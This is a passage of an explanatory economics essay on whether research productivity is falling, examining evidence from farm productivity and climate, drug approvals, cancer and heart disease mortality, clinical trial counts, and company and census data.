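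Their preprint first relates national farm total factor productivity (TFP) to a stock of public research that contributes for up to 50 years. They estimate the shape of the lag from the data, and the effect peaks around the thirtieth year. In a separate regression, they relate yearly swings in TFP to the weather. Temperatures above 25°C reduce TFP, and 3°C of warming would lower it by more than 10 percent. They then combine the weather estimates with climate projections to calculate how much extra research would offset the loss.

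By 2050, climate change lowers farm total factor productivity by 7.8 to 13.1 percent, depending on the emissions scenario. Offsetting that takes a knowledge stock 17 to 28 percent larger. If the country could wait for the research to have its full effect, it would need to permanently add only about $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion a year to a public research budget of roughly $5 billion.

If the deadline is 2050, the increase in research spending cannot wait. Most research from the 2030s and 2040s will not have reached its peak effect by then, so spending has to rise far above its eventual level. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues find that it would have to grow by 5.2 to 7.8 percent every year from 2021 to 2050, reaching roughly five to nine times its starting level. The extra cost is $208 billion to $434 billion over the 30 years. Public spending grew by only 0.5 percent a year between 1970 and 2020.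 With a deadline of 2100 instead, the required growth is 0.3 to 2.2 percent a year.

This spending would only keep TFP from falling below its current level, and raising it would take still more, as Stanford's Center on Food Security and the Environment (2025) noted in announcing the results. Meanwhile, WTTW's *Scientists Shielding Farming From Climate Change Need More Public Funding* (2025) reported that Ortiz-Bobea and other experts had seen field trials stop and postdoctoral jobs disappear as the Trump administration cut research programs. With a 30-year lag, most of the effect of these cuts on farm productivity would come in the 2050s.

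The dollar figures depend heavily on e. TFP and the knowledge stock both rose for most of the period, and two rising series can look related when they are not. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues reply that theory already establishes research as the main driver of farm TFP. That is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. When they control for a straight-line time trend, e drops toward the 0.3 of earlier studies. At 0.3, offsetting even the smallest projected loss would take a knowledge stock about 31 percent larger, rather than 17 percent larger. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues also assume that farmers will not get better at coping with heat, which raises the estimated damage, and that a hot year has no lasting effect on productivity growth, which may lower it.

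The same work gives a rough idea of how much climate change has distorted the estimates of β. Under a middle emissions scenario, the projected loss of TFP by 2025 is 5.6 percent, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 11.2 percent to a gain of 0.2 percent. If corn yields had suffered the whole 5.6 percent loss in the 25 years before 2009, which is a generous assumption, yield growth at the end of the period would have been about 1.2 percent a year without climate change, instead of about 1.0 percent. On the broad count, corn's research productivity would then have fallen about 10-fold instead of 12-fold, and β would be about 4 instead of 4.5. Switching between the two counts of research changes β by more than that.

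## Does medical research save fewer lives for the same effort?

Medicine has no single measure of progress like bushels per acre or transistors per chip. Bloom and colleagues use two, the number of new drugs that reach the market and the years of life saved as death rates fall. Research effort has grown several-fold on either measure. How far research productivity has fallen varies a great deal by disease and depends on how one counts the research.

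### New drugs per researcher

A new molecular entity is a drug whose active ingredient the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never approved before. The FDA's yearly count of these drugs includes nearly every pharmaceutical advance of the last half century, and it showed little trend between 1970 and 2015. For research spending, Bloom and colleagues use an annual survey that PhRMA, the drug industry's American trade association, has taken of its members since 1970. The survey includes work these companies do abroad but omits research that foreign companies do outside the United States.

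Dividing this spending by the skilled wage gives a 9-fold rise in effective research from 1970 to 2014. Approvals per unit of research fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall of 5-fold. At that rate of decline, 3.5 percent a year, approvals per unit of research halve about every 20 years. Bloom and colleagues also report that research grew 6.0 percent a year. That rate gives a 9-fold rise by 2007 but about a 13-fold rise by 2014, so the 9-fold figure may describe the rise to 2007.

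Drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and his co-authors had already reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. They named this "Eroom's Law," after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell estimates that approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar had fallen roughly a hundredfold by 2010, which matches halving every nine years for 60 years. Over the same decades, some drug-research tools improved as fast as computer chips, and the cost of reading DNA fell even faster.

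Most of the gap between the half-lives of nine and 20 years comes from the years that each study covers. Up to 2007, the 11-fold fall in the Bloom data works out to 6.5 percent a year, a half-life of about 11 years. The remaining difference is about the size one would expect from the deflators. Scannell and his co-authors adjusted spending for inflation, while Bloom and colleagues divided it by wages, which usually rise faster than prices.

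The estimate also depends on the choice of wage. As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less exceptional, so the wage of a researcher of constant ability may have risen faster than the average graduate's wage. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) allow for this in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. Approvals per unit of research then fall by 2.5 percent a year instead of 3.5 percent, with a half-life of 27 years. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead of a wage gives a decline of 2.4 percent a year. The main text of the 2020 version covers the drug results only briefly.

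### Approvals since 2007

The drug estimate depends heavily on its end date because approvals have recovered. In *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, Riccaboni (2012) found that new drug launches fell from the mid-1990s to 2005 and then settled at about 20 a year. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency approved an average of about 47 novel drugs a year from 2016 to 2025, including 46 in 2025. Its average since 2007 is 38, which implies about 29 a year from 2007 to 2015. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists the year's 46th approval on October 9, so 2026 matched the 2025 total with almost three months left.

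Approvals seem to have recovered to a higher level and then levelled off. They averaged 46 a year from 2016 to 2020 and 47 a year from 2021 to 2025, though single years ranged from 22 to 59. If effective research kept growing at 6 percent a year, approvals per unit of research fell by more than a fifth between the two periods, but if research grew slowly, productivity has held up.

A count of approvals also gives every drug the same weight. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three new drugs in a typical year become commercial successes. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 treat rare diseases, which the FDA defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Twenty of the 46 work by a mechanism that no earlier drug used. Some treat dry eye, hot flashes or chronic hives, which improves life without extending it. If companies have moved toward drugs for small groups of patients,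 the number of approvals could rise without any increase in the benefit to the average American.

The causes of the long decline are also disputed. Scannell and his co-authors emphasized stricter regulation. Others blame management, or the way the industry has split up work that single companies once did from start to finish. Bloom and colleagues cite Akcigit and Liu, who suggest that rival companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. If stricter rules caused part of the decline, changing them could reverse that part.

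### Turning death rates into years of life

Approvals also combine every kind of illness. Bloom and colleagues prefer to study single diseases and ask how many years of life each year's progress adds.

Bloom and colleagues measure gains in life expectancy in years rather than percentages because life expectancy grows in a nearly straight line. Since 1950, American life expectancy has risen by about 1.8 years per decade at birth and 0.9 at age 65. Life expectancy at birth rose faster in the first half of the twentieth century, by about 3.8 years per decade. The highest female life expectancy in any country has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840, according to a study by Oeppen and Vaupel that Bloom and colleagues cite. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues therefore count research productivity as constant if the same effort adds the same number of years each decade. This is an easier test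 than the one they apply to chips and crops, where the same effort has to add the same percentage.

The formula has three factors:

years of life saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

It comes from a simple model in which people face a constant yearly risk d of dying from the disease and a constant yearly risk m of dying from anything else. Life expectancy is then 1/(d + m). If d falls by a small amount Δ, life expectancy rises by Δ/(d + m)², which is the same as:

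d/(d + m) × 1/(d + m) × Δ/d

The first factor is the share of deaths that the disease causes, the middle one is life expectancy, and the last is the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. Life expectancy appears because the risks of death don't change with age in this model. Anyone saved from the disease can expect to live as many more years as anyone else, so each person who dies from it loses that many years.

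Suppose that each year, in a group of 1,000 people, 10 die of the disease and 40 die of other causes. Life expectancy is 1/0.05, or 20 years, and the disease causes a fifth of all deaths. If better treatment lowers its death rate by 2 percent in a year, from 10 to 9.8, the gain is 0.2 × 20 × 0.02, or 0.08 years per person. That is about a month each, or 80 years for the group. Calculating the new life expectancy directly gives the same gain, since 1/0.0498 is 20.08.

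Real risks of death rise steeply with age, but the formula needs one correction to account for this. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo showed that the same three factors apply to any number of diseases whose risks vary with age, and that the correction is zero when the death rate falls by the same percentage at every age.

The result also depends on how many people the disease kills. If the death rate from the disease in the example had already halved from 10 to 5, the disease would cause a ninth of all deaths, and another 2 percent fall would save 49 years per 1,000 people instead of 80. Doctors making the same percentage progress would therefore appear to achieve less.

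### Papers as a measure of effort

Research spending is harder to divide by disease than by crop, because agencies and companies rarely report budgets by disease and a discovery in one field often helps patients in another. Bloom and colleagues therefore count scientific papers instead, using PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, which tags papers with standard subject terms. For each of cancer, breast cancer and heart disease, the broad count includes every paper tagged with that disease, and the narrow count includes only those also labeled as clinical trials.

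This approach uses the number of papers to measure research effort, whereas other studies have used it to measure research output. A count of papers needs no research deflator, so doubts about the skilled wage do not affect it. But it assumes that the effort behind a typical paper has stayed the same. If scientists divided the same work into twice as many papers, measured effort would double and measured research productivity would halve, even though the research and its benefit to patients had not changed.

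The number of papers gives some information about research effort. The economist Frank Lichtenberg compared cancers of different organs and found that those with more research publications later had larger gains in survival. He also estimated that research saved 566,000 years of potential life before age 75 in 2013. But funding seems to matter. In his earlier estimates, which Lichtenberg (2018) summarizes, cancer death rates were unrelated to the number of past papers that had received no research funding. A count of funded papers might therefore measure effort better than a count of all papers.

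*The Impact of Biomedical Research on U.S. Cancer Mortality* reports that cancers attract more papers as they become more common. Some of the growth in publications on a disease may therefore reflect growth in the number of people who have it.

### Cancer, breast cancer and heart disease

For the two cancer series, Bloom and colleagues take the five-year survival rate of patients aged 50 and over from the National Cancer Institute's records, smooth it, and convert it into a death rate by taking the negative of its natural logarithm. A survival rate of 50 percent becomes a death rate of 0.69. For heart disease, they use the share of all Americans aged 55 to 64 who die of it each year, because many of the people whose lives were saved never fell ill.

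The table gives the working paper's results for the cancers from 1975 to 2006 and for heart disease from 1968 to 2011. The change in years of life saved is the rise in research divided by the fall in research productivity.

| Disease | Count of research | Rise in research | Change in years of life saved per year | Fall in research productivity | Decline per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
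| All cancers | Publications | 3.5-fold | 2.9-fold rise | 1.2-fold | 0.6% | 116 years |
| All cancers | Trials | 14.1-fold | 2.9-fold rise | 4.8-fold | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Breast cancer | Publications | 5.9-fold | 28% fall | 8.2-fold | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Breast cancer | Trials | 16.3-fold | 28% fall | 22.6-fold | 10.1% | 7 years |
| Heart disease | Publications | 5.1-fold | 4% fall | 5.3-fold | 3.7% | 19 years |
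| Heart disease | Trials | 24.2-fold | 4% fall | 25.3-fold | 7.2% | 10 years |

The paper's summary of all the case studies gives yearly rates of 5.7 percent for cancer trials and 6.1 percent for breast cancer publications, but its detailed results give 5.1 and 6.8 percent. The detailed rates match the total declines, since a 4.8-fold fall over 31 years is 5.1 percent a year and an 8.2-fold fall is 6.8 percent. NBER, which issued the working paper, gives 5.2 percent for cancer trials in its 2017 summary, *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, and describes the medical results as "more mixed" than those for chips and crops.

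Cancer treatment saved almost three times as many years of life in 2006 as in 1975, and the number of cancer papers grew only slightly faster, so research productivity per publication hardly fell. For heart disease, the years of life saved each year stayed about level, so the whole measured decline in productivity comes from the growth in papers or trials.

The fall in research productivity is four times as large when measured by trials as when measured by all cancer publications, only because the number of trials grew four times as much. Some of that growth may reflect a change in how doctors do research. If they once published their experience with a new treatment and later had to test it in a formal trial, the number of trials would rise even if the amount of research stayed the same. Counting all publications avoids this problem but includes laboratory studies that may be decades from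 helping anyone.

### Why research productivity rose before it fell

Research productivity for both cancer series rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, a reversal that a single factor for all three decades doesn't show. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 years to less than one. From 1985 on, research productivity for cancer fell by about 10 percent a year, twice the average rate of decline for the whole period.

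The number of years of life saved annually rose and then fell because cancer mortality declined slowly in the 1970s, quickly around 1990 and slowly again later. For all cancers, it peaked at more than 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and dropped to around 60 in the 2000s. The 2.9-fold overall rise implies that it was only about 20 in 1975.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas may become easier to find in some areas before they become harder. A treatment that works on one tumor can suggest others, and a new field may need years to develop its methods before it produces its best results. The equation behind β can't represent such a phase, because it assumes that every advance makes the next one harder by the same percentage. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* in What's New Under the Sun also notes periods, mostly before 1990, when constant effort brought constant or increasing gains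 in health. An estimate for cancer that began in 1985 would therefore show a much steeper decline in returns than one that began in 1975, and neither starting year is obviously right. The apparent rise and fall in research productivity could also come from the way survival is measured.

### Earlier diagnosis and fewer smokers

Five-year survival is measured from diagnosis, so it can rise even if nobody lives longer. A woman whose breast cancer will kill her at 70 regardless of treatment counts as a death if doctors find it when she is 67, but as a five-year survivor if screening finds it when she is 64. Screening also finds slow-growing tumors that would never have killed anyone, and patients with these tumors raise the survival rate.

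Small changes of this kind have large effects on measured output. In the earlier example, suppose five-year survival rises from 50 to 51 percent in one year, purely because doctors find tumors earlier. The logarithm turns this into a 2.9 percent fall in the death rate, which the formula converts into 114 years of life saved per 1,000 people. That is as much as in the best years of the real cancer series, even though no one lives longer.

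Early detection probably exaggerates the hump in research productivity. Mammography spread widely in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, and a test for prostate cancer followed soon after. While the share of patients whose tumors were found early was growing, survival rose faster than treatment alone could explain. The extra gains faded once most of the people likely to take the tests were taking them. Research productivity would therefore look too high around 1990 and then appear to collapse. But early detection also saves lives, and researchers developed the tests, so some of the gain belongs in the measure. No simple correction separates that part from the rest.

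The heart disease estimate avoids this problem because it uses the death rate of everyone aged 55 to 64, diagnosed or not, but it is more affected by changes in behavior. Smoking among American adults has fallen by more than half since the mid-1960s, which has reduced heart attacks. The years of life this saved count as output of current heart research, although the research that established the danger of smoking was mostly complete before 1968. If giving up smoking accounted for a larger share of the gains in the 1970s than in the 2000s, part of the measured fall in research productivity reflects the end of that one-time gain. If its share grew, the true fall is steeper than measured.

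Smoking affects the cancer figures less directly, by changing the mix of patients. Lung cancer kills most of the people who develop it. If 20 percent of lung cancer patients and 70 percent of other cancer patients survive for five years, a drop in lung cancer from 30 to 20 percent of cases raises overall survival from 55 to 60 percent, although no patient has a better chance than before. The survival rate also captures little of the benefit of preventing lung cancer, because it excludes people who never develop cancer. The breast cancer series has neither of these problems, but it relies the most on screening.

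### How long ideas take to reach patients

Research published in 2006 can have had little effect on how many patients survived that year. Lichtenberg (2018), in *The Long-run Impact of New Medical Ideas on Cancer Survival and Mortality*, compared cancers by how quickly new ideas spread through the papers about them. Five-year survival was strongly related to the novelty of ideas in papers published 12 to 24 years earlier. If that lag is right, the gains in 2006 came mostly from research published between 1982 and 1994, and the gains in 1975 mostly from research published between 1951 and 1963.

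As with crops, such a lag distorts the rate of decline only if research changes pace. Cancer research sped up after Congress greatly expanded federal funding with the National Cancer Act of 1971. With a lag of 12 to 24 years, the results would have arrived between about 1983 and 1995, and the peak in years of life saved falls in the middle of that period. Dividing the years saved by the number of papers published in the same year would then make researchers look unproductive in the 1970s, because their results had not yet arrived, and unusually productive in the late 1980s. The spread of screening also fits these dates, and the survival rate can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

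Trials should affect patients sooner than laboratory work does, since doctors can use the result of a large trial soon after it appears. Comparing papers and patients in the same year is therefore a bigger problem for the publication counts than for the trial counts.

### Are there really more trials?

In *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024), Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller argue that the recent rise in medical research effort, as measured by the number of clinical trials, comes from misclassified papers. PubMed's label for clinical trials also covers many papers that only discuss trials, such as reviews of earlier results, and it misses some real ones. The National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, applied the label to 19,937 papers in 2005 but only 7,518 in 2006, apparently because it had switched to more specific labels.

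To get a better count, Durvasula and colleagues read about 3,000 abstracts by hand and found that 11 percent reported a trial of a drug in people. They then had GPT-4, a large language model, label 64,000 abstracts and used those labels to train smaller models. These sorted 1.8 million candidate papers published since 2010 and identified about 152,000 as trials. Roughly 18 percent of the papers identified as trials were not, but an error rate that stayed constant over time would not create or hide a trend.

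The number of trials stayed close to its 2010 level of 10,903 every year. The share with public funding and the number of citations from leading journals also hardly changed. Meanwhile, the number of other papers that cited trials nearly doubled. In a sample of 200 of these, 37 percent were reviews, 30.5 percent were observational studies of patients, and 21.5 percent were laboratory or animal studies. Reviews accounted for much of the growth. By PubMed's labels, their number rose by 59 percent between 2013 and 2019. The growth was also concentrated outside the United States, with China's output up about 225 percent.

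Durvasula and colleagues combine this with a finding by Sertkaya and co-authors that trials and drug development cost about the same in 2018 as in 2000. They argue that if neither the number of trials nor their cost has risen, there is little evidence that the drug industry has become less productive since 2010.

That conclusion is more consistent with the Bloom estimates than it first appears. In the drug data of Bloom and colleagues, research productivity stopped falling in 2007 and then rose. If trials stayed level after 2010 while approvals increased, approvals per trial also rose. The two studies' conclusions differ on the earlier long decline, which the new data do not cover. The cancer estimates end in 2006, and only the last two years of the heart disease estimates overlap with the new count. Durvasula and colleagues start in 2010 because medical journals had only just agreed on a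 standard format for reporting trials, so their method is hard to extend back to 1975.

Their count also leaves out trials of surgery, radiotherapy and medical devices, which matter for cancer and heart disease. Companies could spend more on research without publishing more trials if they did more laboratory work or abandoned more projects before any trial. Durvasula and colleagues answer that they know of no evidence that early research has become more expensive, and that advances such as the Human Genome Project have probably made it cheaper.

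For padding to explain the entire measured decline in research productivity, assuming the first year's count had none, it would have to make up only 17 percent of the final year's publications on all cancers (2006), but 79 percent of the trials. For heart disease, it would have to make up 81 percent of publications and 96 percent of trials, and for breast cancer, 88 and 96 percent.

Reviews and editorials made up about 40 percent of the sample that Durvasula and colleagues read. Removing 40 percent of papers from the last year and none from the first, an assumption that favors the critics, turns the decline for all cancers into a 1.4-fold rise. Heart disease would still show a decline of about 3-fold, and breast cancer about 5-fold. Misclassified papers could explain the whole per-publication decline for all cancers, but not for the other two diseases. For breast cancer, the larger worry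 is the effect of screening on survival. The decline for heart disease is the most convincing, because its death rate doesn't depend on diagnosis and the number of papers grew about 5-fold without any increase in the years of life saved.

### Why medicine has no β

Bloom and colleagues report a half-life for every medical measure but no β, because calculating β requires dividing by a growth rate that depends on the unit chosen for medical technology.

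Suppose that research productivity across medicine falls by 4 percent a year. The estimate of β then depends on how the level of technology is measured. Life expectancy at birth grows by 0.18 years annually on a base of about 75 years, or 0.24 percent, which gives a β of about 17. Life expectancy at 65 grows by 0.09 years annually on a base of about 17, or 0.53 percent, which gives a β of about 7.5. A measure based on percentage falls in death rates would give a third value, even though the research and the patients are the same. Counts of new drugs have the same problem. Adding 40 drugs to a stock of 1,000 is 4 percent growth, but the size of the stock, and so the growth rate, depends on the year the count begins.

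Even without a β, the yearly declines imply that heart disease research would have had to grow by 3.7 to 7.2 percent a year to keep saving as many years of life each year as it had in the past, assuming no duplication of work. If past progress makes further progress harder, saving years of life twice as fast would use up the easier discoveries twice as fast, and research would have to grow by 7.4 to 14.4 percent a year. If stricter rules or a large increase in minor papers caused the decline instead, a faster pace would not raise the required growth rate in this way.

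## What do the records of individual companies show?

Bloom and colleagues chose chips, crops and diseases because good data exist for them, but these fields make up a small part of the economy and may not be typical. A version of Young's objection could also still apply. If the number of chip companies had grown as fast as research on chips, and each company worked on its own kind of chip, research productivity could be constant within every kind. Bloom and colleagues therefore apply the same accounting to individual companies and treat each one as its own product line.

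### Measuring a company's ideas

The data come from Compustat, a commercial database of listed companies' accounts. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as a company's reported research spending divided by the skilled wage. They measure idea output as average yearly growth over a decade in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, using each in turn. They adjust sales and market value for inflation.

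These measures do not count ideas directly. They are used because a company's share price tends to rise on news that it has won a patent, and companies with more patents later grow faster in sales and staff. There is also a theoretical reason to prefer sales and employment to sales per worker. In simple models, workers move between companies until wages are equal, and wages follow sales per worker. A company with a better product therefore hires more people and sells more, but its sales per worker stay close to other companies'.

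Bloom and colleagues start with 15,128 companies that reported research spending after 1980. They divide the period into the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000–2007 and 2010–2015, which leaves out the financial crisis. A company stays in the sample only if its output measure grew on average in at least two consecutive decades, with at least three yearly growth figures in each. For sales, 1,712 companies have two usable decades, 469 have three and 149 have four, so fewer than one in six of the original companies remain.

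The table gives the working paper's results for companies with three decades of data. The slowdown in growth is the fall in research productivity divided by the rise in research.

| Output measure | Companies | Rise in research | Slowdown in growth | Fall in research productivity | Decline per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 469 | 3.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 9.2-fold | 11.1% | 1.1 |
| Market value | 335 | 3.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 6.3-fold | 9.2% | 0.9 |
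| Employment | 319 | 4.0-fold | 4.6-fold | 18.2-fold | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| Sales per worker | 337 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.5% | 1.1 |

The yearly rates cover 20 years, from the middle of the first decade to the middle of the last. Across all four measures and all three sample lengths, the decline runs from 4.2 to 14.5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues summarize it as about 9 percent, a rate at which a company would need roughly 15 times as many researchers after 30 years to keep growing at the same pace. Doubts about the wage series matter little here, because adding a percentage point a year to wage growth only lowers the estimate of the decline based on sales from 11.1 to 10.1 percent, according to their online appendix.

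Companies vary widely, but research productivity measured by sales fell at most of them. It rose at 22 percent of the companies with two decades of data, 12 percent of those with three and 15 percent of those with four. In each group, it changed by less than 1 percent a year at under 5 percent of companies, which Bloom and colleagues treat as strong evidence against constant research productivity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sales growth is so erratic that few companies would show a change that small even if their research productivity were constant. The small share of companies with rising research productivity is stronger evidence, because random swings around a constant should produce a rise at about half of them.

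### Why β is close to one

A company's research productivity falls faster than the whole economy's, but its β is only about a third as large because, as with chips, growth is fast. An annual decline of 11.1 percent and a β of 1.1 imply that inflation-adjusted sales grew by about 10 percent a year, enough to multiply them about sevenfold in 20 years.

These companies have a β close to one, so they resemble American corn in the OECD's example, where constant research added the same number of bushels each year. Their research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, but each percentage point of growth was worth about 7.5 times as much in sales by the end, so a unit of research still added about 80 percent as many dollars of sales as at the start.

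That result weakens the claim that each company is a single product line. Growing companies usually add products, so Young's argument about the whole economy also applies within each company. If the number of products at these companies had grown in proportion to sales, research per product would have halved while growth slowed 2.4-fold, and research productivity within each product would have fallen by only about 1 percent a year. Compustat doesn't record how many product lines a company has, so the company data can't rule this out.

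### Do companies slow down because of how the sample selects them?

Bloom and colleagues drop decades in which a company shrank. They argue that innovation doesn't cause a company to shrink, and negative research productivity has no meaning in their framework. Any such rule risks selecting companies during an unusually good period, and those companies tend to do worse later even if their research hasn't changed.

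Suppose that 900 companies keep their research constant, and that in each decade a company grows by 12 percent a year, grows by 3 percent or shrinks by 6 percent, with equal odds regardless of the decade before. Average growth is 3 percent. Over two decades, 400 of the companies grow in both, averaging 7.5 percent a year in each. Counting only these companies doesn't by itself create a false decline in growth, because the rule applies equally to both decades, but it makes average growth look two and a half times as high as it is. Since β has growth in its denominator, the rule can make β too low.

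The false decline comes from the way companies enter the data. Compustat covers a company once it is listed, and companies may tend to list when business is booming. Suppose that each of the 900 companies lists only in a decade when it grows by 12 percent, and that 300 list in the first decade. In the next decade, 100 of these grow by 12 percent, 100 grow by 3 percent and 100 shrink. After dropping the last group, an economist would see average growth fall from 12 to 7.5 percent while research stayed constant, and would conclude that research productivity had fallen 1.6-fold, or 4.7 percent a year. With the shrinking companies included, growth would fall from 12 to 3 percent, a false decline of 4-fold, so dropping them hides part of the problem in this case.

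Selection could explain some of the decline in the real data. The 2.4-fold slowdown in sales growth accounts for about 4.4 of the 11.1 percentage points of decline, and growth in research effort accounts for the other 6.7. Even if selection caused the entire slowdown, research productivity would still have fallen 3.8-fold, with a β of about 0.7.

Bloom and colleagues vary the rules for the 469 companies with three decades of sales data:

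| Change to the rules | Companies | Rise in research | Fall in research productivity | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 11.1% |
| Count growth below 1% as 1% | 986 | 2.3-fold | 7.9-fold | 10.3% |
| Same, and cap an equal number of the highest rates | 986 | 2.3-fold | 6.0-fold | 8.9% |
| Require research to rise | 356 | 5.1-fold | 11.6-fold | 12.3% |
| Drop companies with any shrinking decade | 367 | 5.6-fold | 17.9-fold | 14.4% |
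| Use median instead of mean yearly growth | 586 | 3.8-fold | 6.3-fold | 9.2% |

The second and third rows are the most useful because they restore the shrinking companies and double the sample. Research then rises only 2.3-fold, so the slowdown in sales growth, which is 3.4-fold in the second row, explains more of the decline than before. But the 1 percent floor on growth is arbitrary. A company that goes from 10 percent growth to shrinking counts as a 10-fold fall in output, and it would count as a 20-fold fall if the floor were half a percent.

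Bloom and colleagues also report a version that gives every company equal weight, whereas their main estimates give more weight to companies with more researchers. The two sets of figures match in every digit, which is more likely a copying error than a coincidence, so it is hard to count this version as a check. None of the alternative versions addresses how companies enter the data, because each follows companies from the decade in which they first appear.

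### The manufacturing census

The 2020 version adds a check that partly avoids this problem. Bloom and colleagues match the Census Bureau's surveys of American factories in 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012 to its surveys of company research. These surveys are mandatory and include unlisted companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. The Census Bureau also checks large companies' answers against tax and social security records, whereas listed companies might adjust their reported research spending to impress investors.

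Research productivity falls by 7.8 percent a year in these data, a half-life of about nine years. The surveys also record how many scientists and engineers do research. Measuring effort by this count needs no deflator and lowers the decline to 6.0 percent a year. Spending per scientist must therefore have risen faster than the skilled wage, either because researchers' pay outgrew that of other graduates or because laboratories spent more on equipment.

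Both estimates are well below the 13.6 percent a year that Compustat gives for sales over two decades, as one would expect if using only publicly listed companies exaggerates the decline. Other differences between the sources could also explain the gap. The census sample has 1,300 companies and 2,700 observations, about two per company, so most companies contribute a single ten-year comparison. It also leaves out companies' business abroad, which Compustat includes. A company that moved its factories overseas but kept its laboratories in the United States would show falling sales despite steady research, which would make the census decline too steep. Economists have since applied similar accounting to German and Chinese companies.

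### Ideas or customers?

A company can increase its sales by inventing something or by taking customers from a rival, and sales data don't distinguish between the two. Excluding decades in which a company shrank makes this problem worse. If one company takes $10 million of business from another, the winner's growth counts as idea output, and the loser may drop out of the sample.

Competition can also make research productivity seem to fall even when ideas are not getting harder to find. Suppose two companies share a market that grows by 2 percent a year, and both double their research because either would lose market share if it alone did not. If their market shares stay the same, each still grows by 2 percent a year, so its measured research productivity halves.

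Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, argue that rivalry of this kind has grown and that ideas are not getting harder to find. They use census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly observations of individual factories, including many that belong to small companies. Their model is the knowledge-stock model of farm research with a simpler rule for how research ages:

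K next year = research this year + (1 − δ) × K this year

K is now a single company's stock of research, and e measures how strongly the productivity of its factories responds to that stock. The obsolescence rate, δ, is the share of the stock that loses its commercial value each year, mostly because rivals bring out something better.

Ando and colleagues compare factories within the same narrow industry and find that e rose from 0.010 in 1977–1991 to 0.019 in 2008–2018. Doubling a company's research was associated with about 0.7 percent higher productivity in the first period and 1.3 percent in the last. Because successful companies may simply spend more on research, Ando and colleagues also estimate e using only the part of research spending predicted by changes in federal tax credits, and they find the same rise. When they compare each factory only with itself over time, e is lower but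 still rises, from 0.001 to 0.010.

They also calculate the return on an extra dollar of research, which is e multiplied by the ratio of sales to K. With an obsolescence rate of 15 percent, the return rises from 8.8 to 23.5 percent a year.

The contrast with Bloom and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest, because they measure how fast a company grows per researcher, while Ando and colleagues measure how much more productive a company is if it has done more research. Under the conversion used for farms, where β is 1/e if research grows steadily, the rise in e lowers β from 100 to about 53. Neither value is a believable β for manufacturing, since a comparison within industries leaves out most of what companies learn from each other. But an e of 0.019 is still tiny, and even with e nearly doubled, steady growth would require large increases in research.

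Ando and colleagues also ask why companies kept expanding their research if its productivity was falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, and why managers hardly mention it. The β of about one may explain both. Managers care about how much money research brings in, and at the companies in Compustat the sales added per unit of research fell by only about a fifth in 20 years.

If research has become more profitable, companies should do more of it until the return falls back to its cost, which is roughly the interest rate plus the obsolescence rate. Ando and colleagues rule out several reasons why the return has stayed high. Real interest rates fell from 6.9 percent in 1982 to 1.2 percent in 2018, and tax treatment became more generous. They also find no sign that research became harder to expand or that a few employers came to dominate the market for researchers. They conclude by elimination that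 obsolescence must have risen.

Assuming a higher obsolescence rate widens the gap between the estimated return to research and the cost of holding it, instead of closing it as intended. A higher rate raises the cost, but it also shrinks the estimated stock K, which raises the estimated return by more. In the last period, with obsolescence at 15 percent, the return is 23.5 percent and the cost is about 16 percent before taxes. With obsolescence at 30 percent, the return is 48.3 percent and the cost is about 31 percent.

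Their other evidence doesn't depend on this calculation. They estimate how a company's research responds to the research of other companies in its industry the year before. Companies cut back when rivals spend more, and this response has grown much stronger since 1990, which suggests that companies increasingly expect rivals to make their own work worthless. Another version of the abstract of *The Rising Returns to R&D* adds that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of research capital and so reduces its contribution to growth. At 15 percent obsolescence, $15 million of research a year sustains $100 million of research capital, and at 30 percent it sustains only $50 million.

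Rising obsolescence would explain why companies need more and more research to keep growing, but it is less clear whether it explains slow growth in the whole economy. When a better product replaces an older one, the company selling the older one loses its profits, but customers keep the improvement. In the model of competition that Ando and colleagues use, growth depends on how often products replace each other and how much better each new one is. If replacement has sped up and productivity growth hasn't, the improvements must have become smaller, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find. Ando and colleagues measure a factory's output by its inflation-adjusted sales, so some of the rise in e may come from companies using research to charge higher prices.

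Rivalry also affects the growth measures that Bloom and colleagues rely on. In *Is R&D rivalry slowing the growth of productive firms?*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find that companies expand less after a rise in their productivity when they face more risk of obsolescence. They estimate that growing rivalry accounts for most of the decline in the rate of job movement between companies from 1997 to 2018. If so, the same idea now leads to less hiring than it once did, and employment growth increasingly understates the output of new ideas. This may partly explain why research productivity falls by 14.5 percent a year when Bloom and colleagues measure output by employment, but by only 4.5 percent when they measure it by sales per worker.

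## Do Germany, China and Japan show the same decline?

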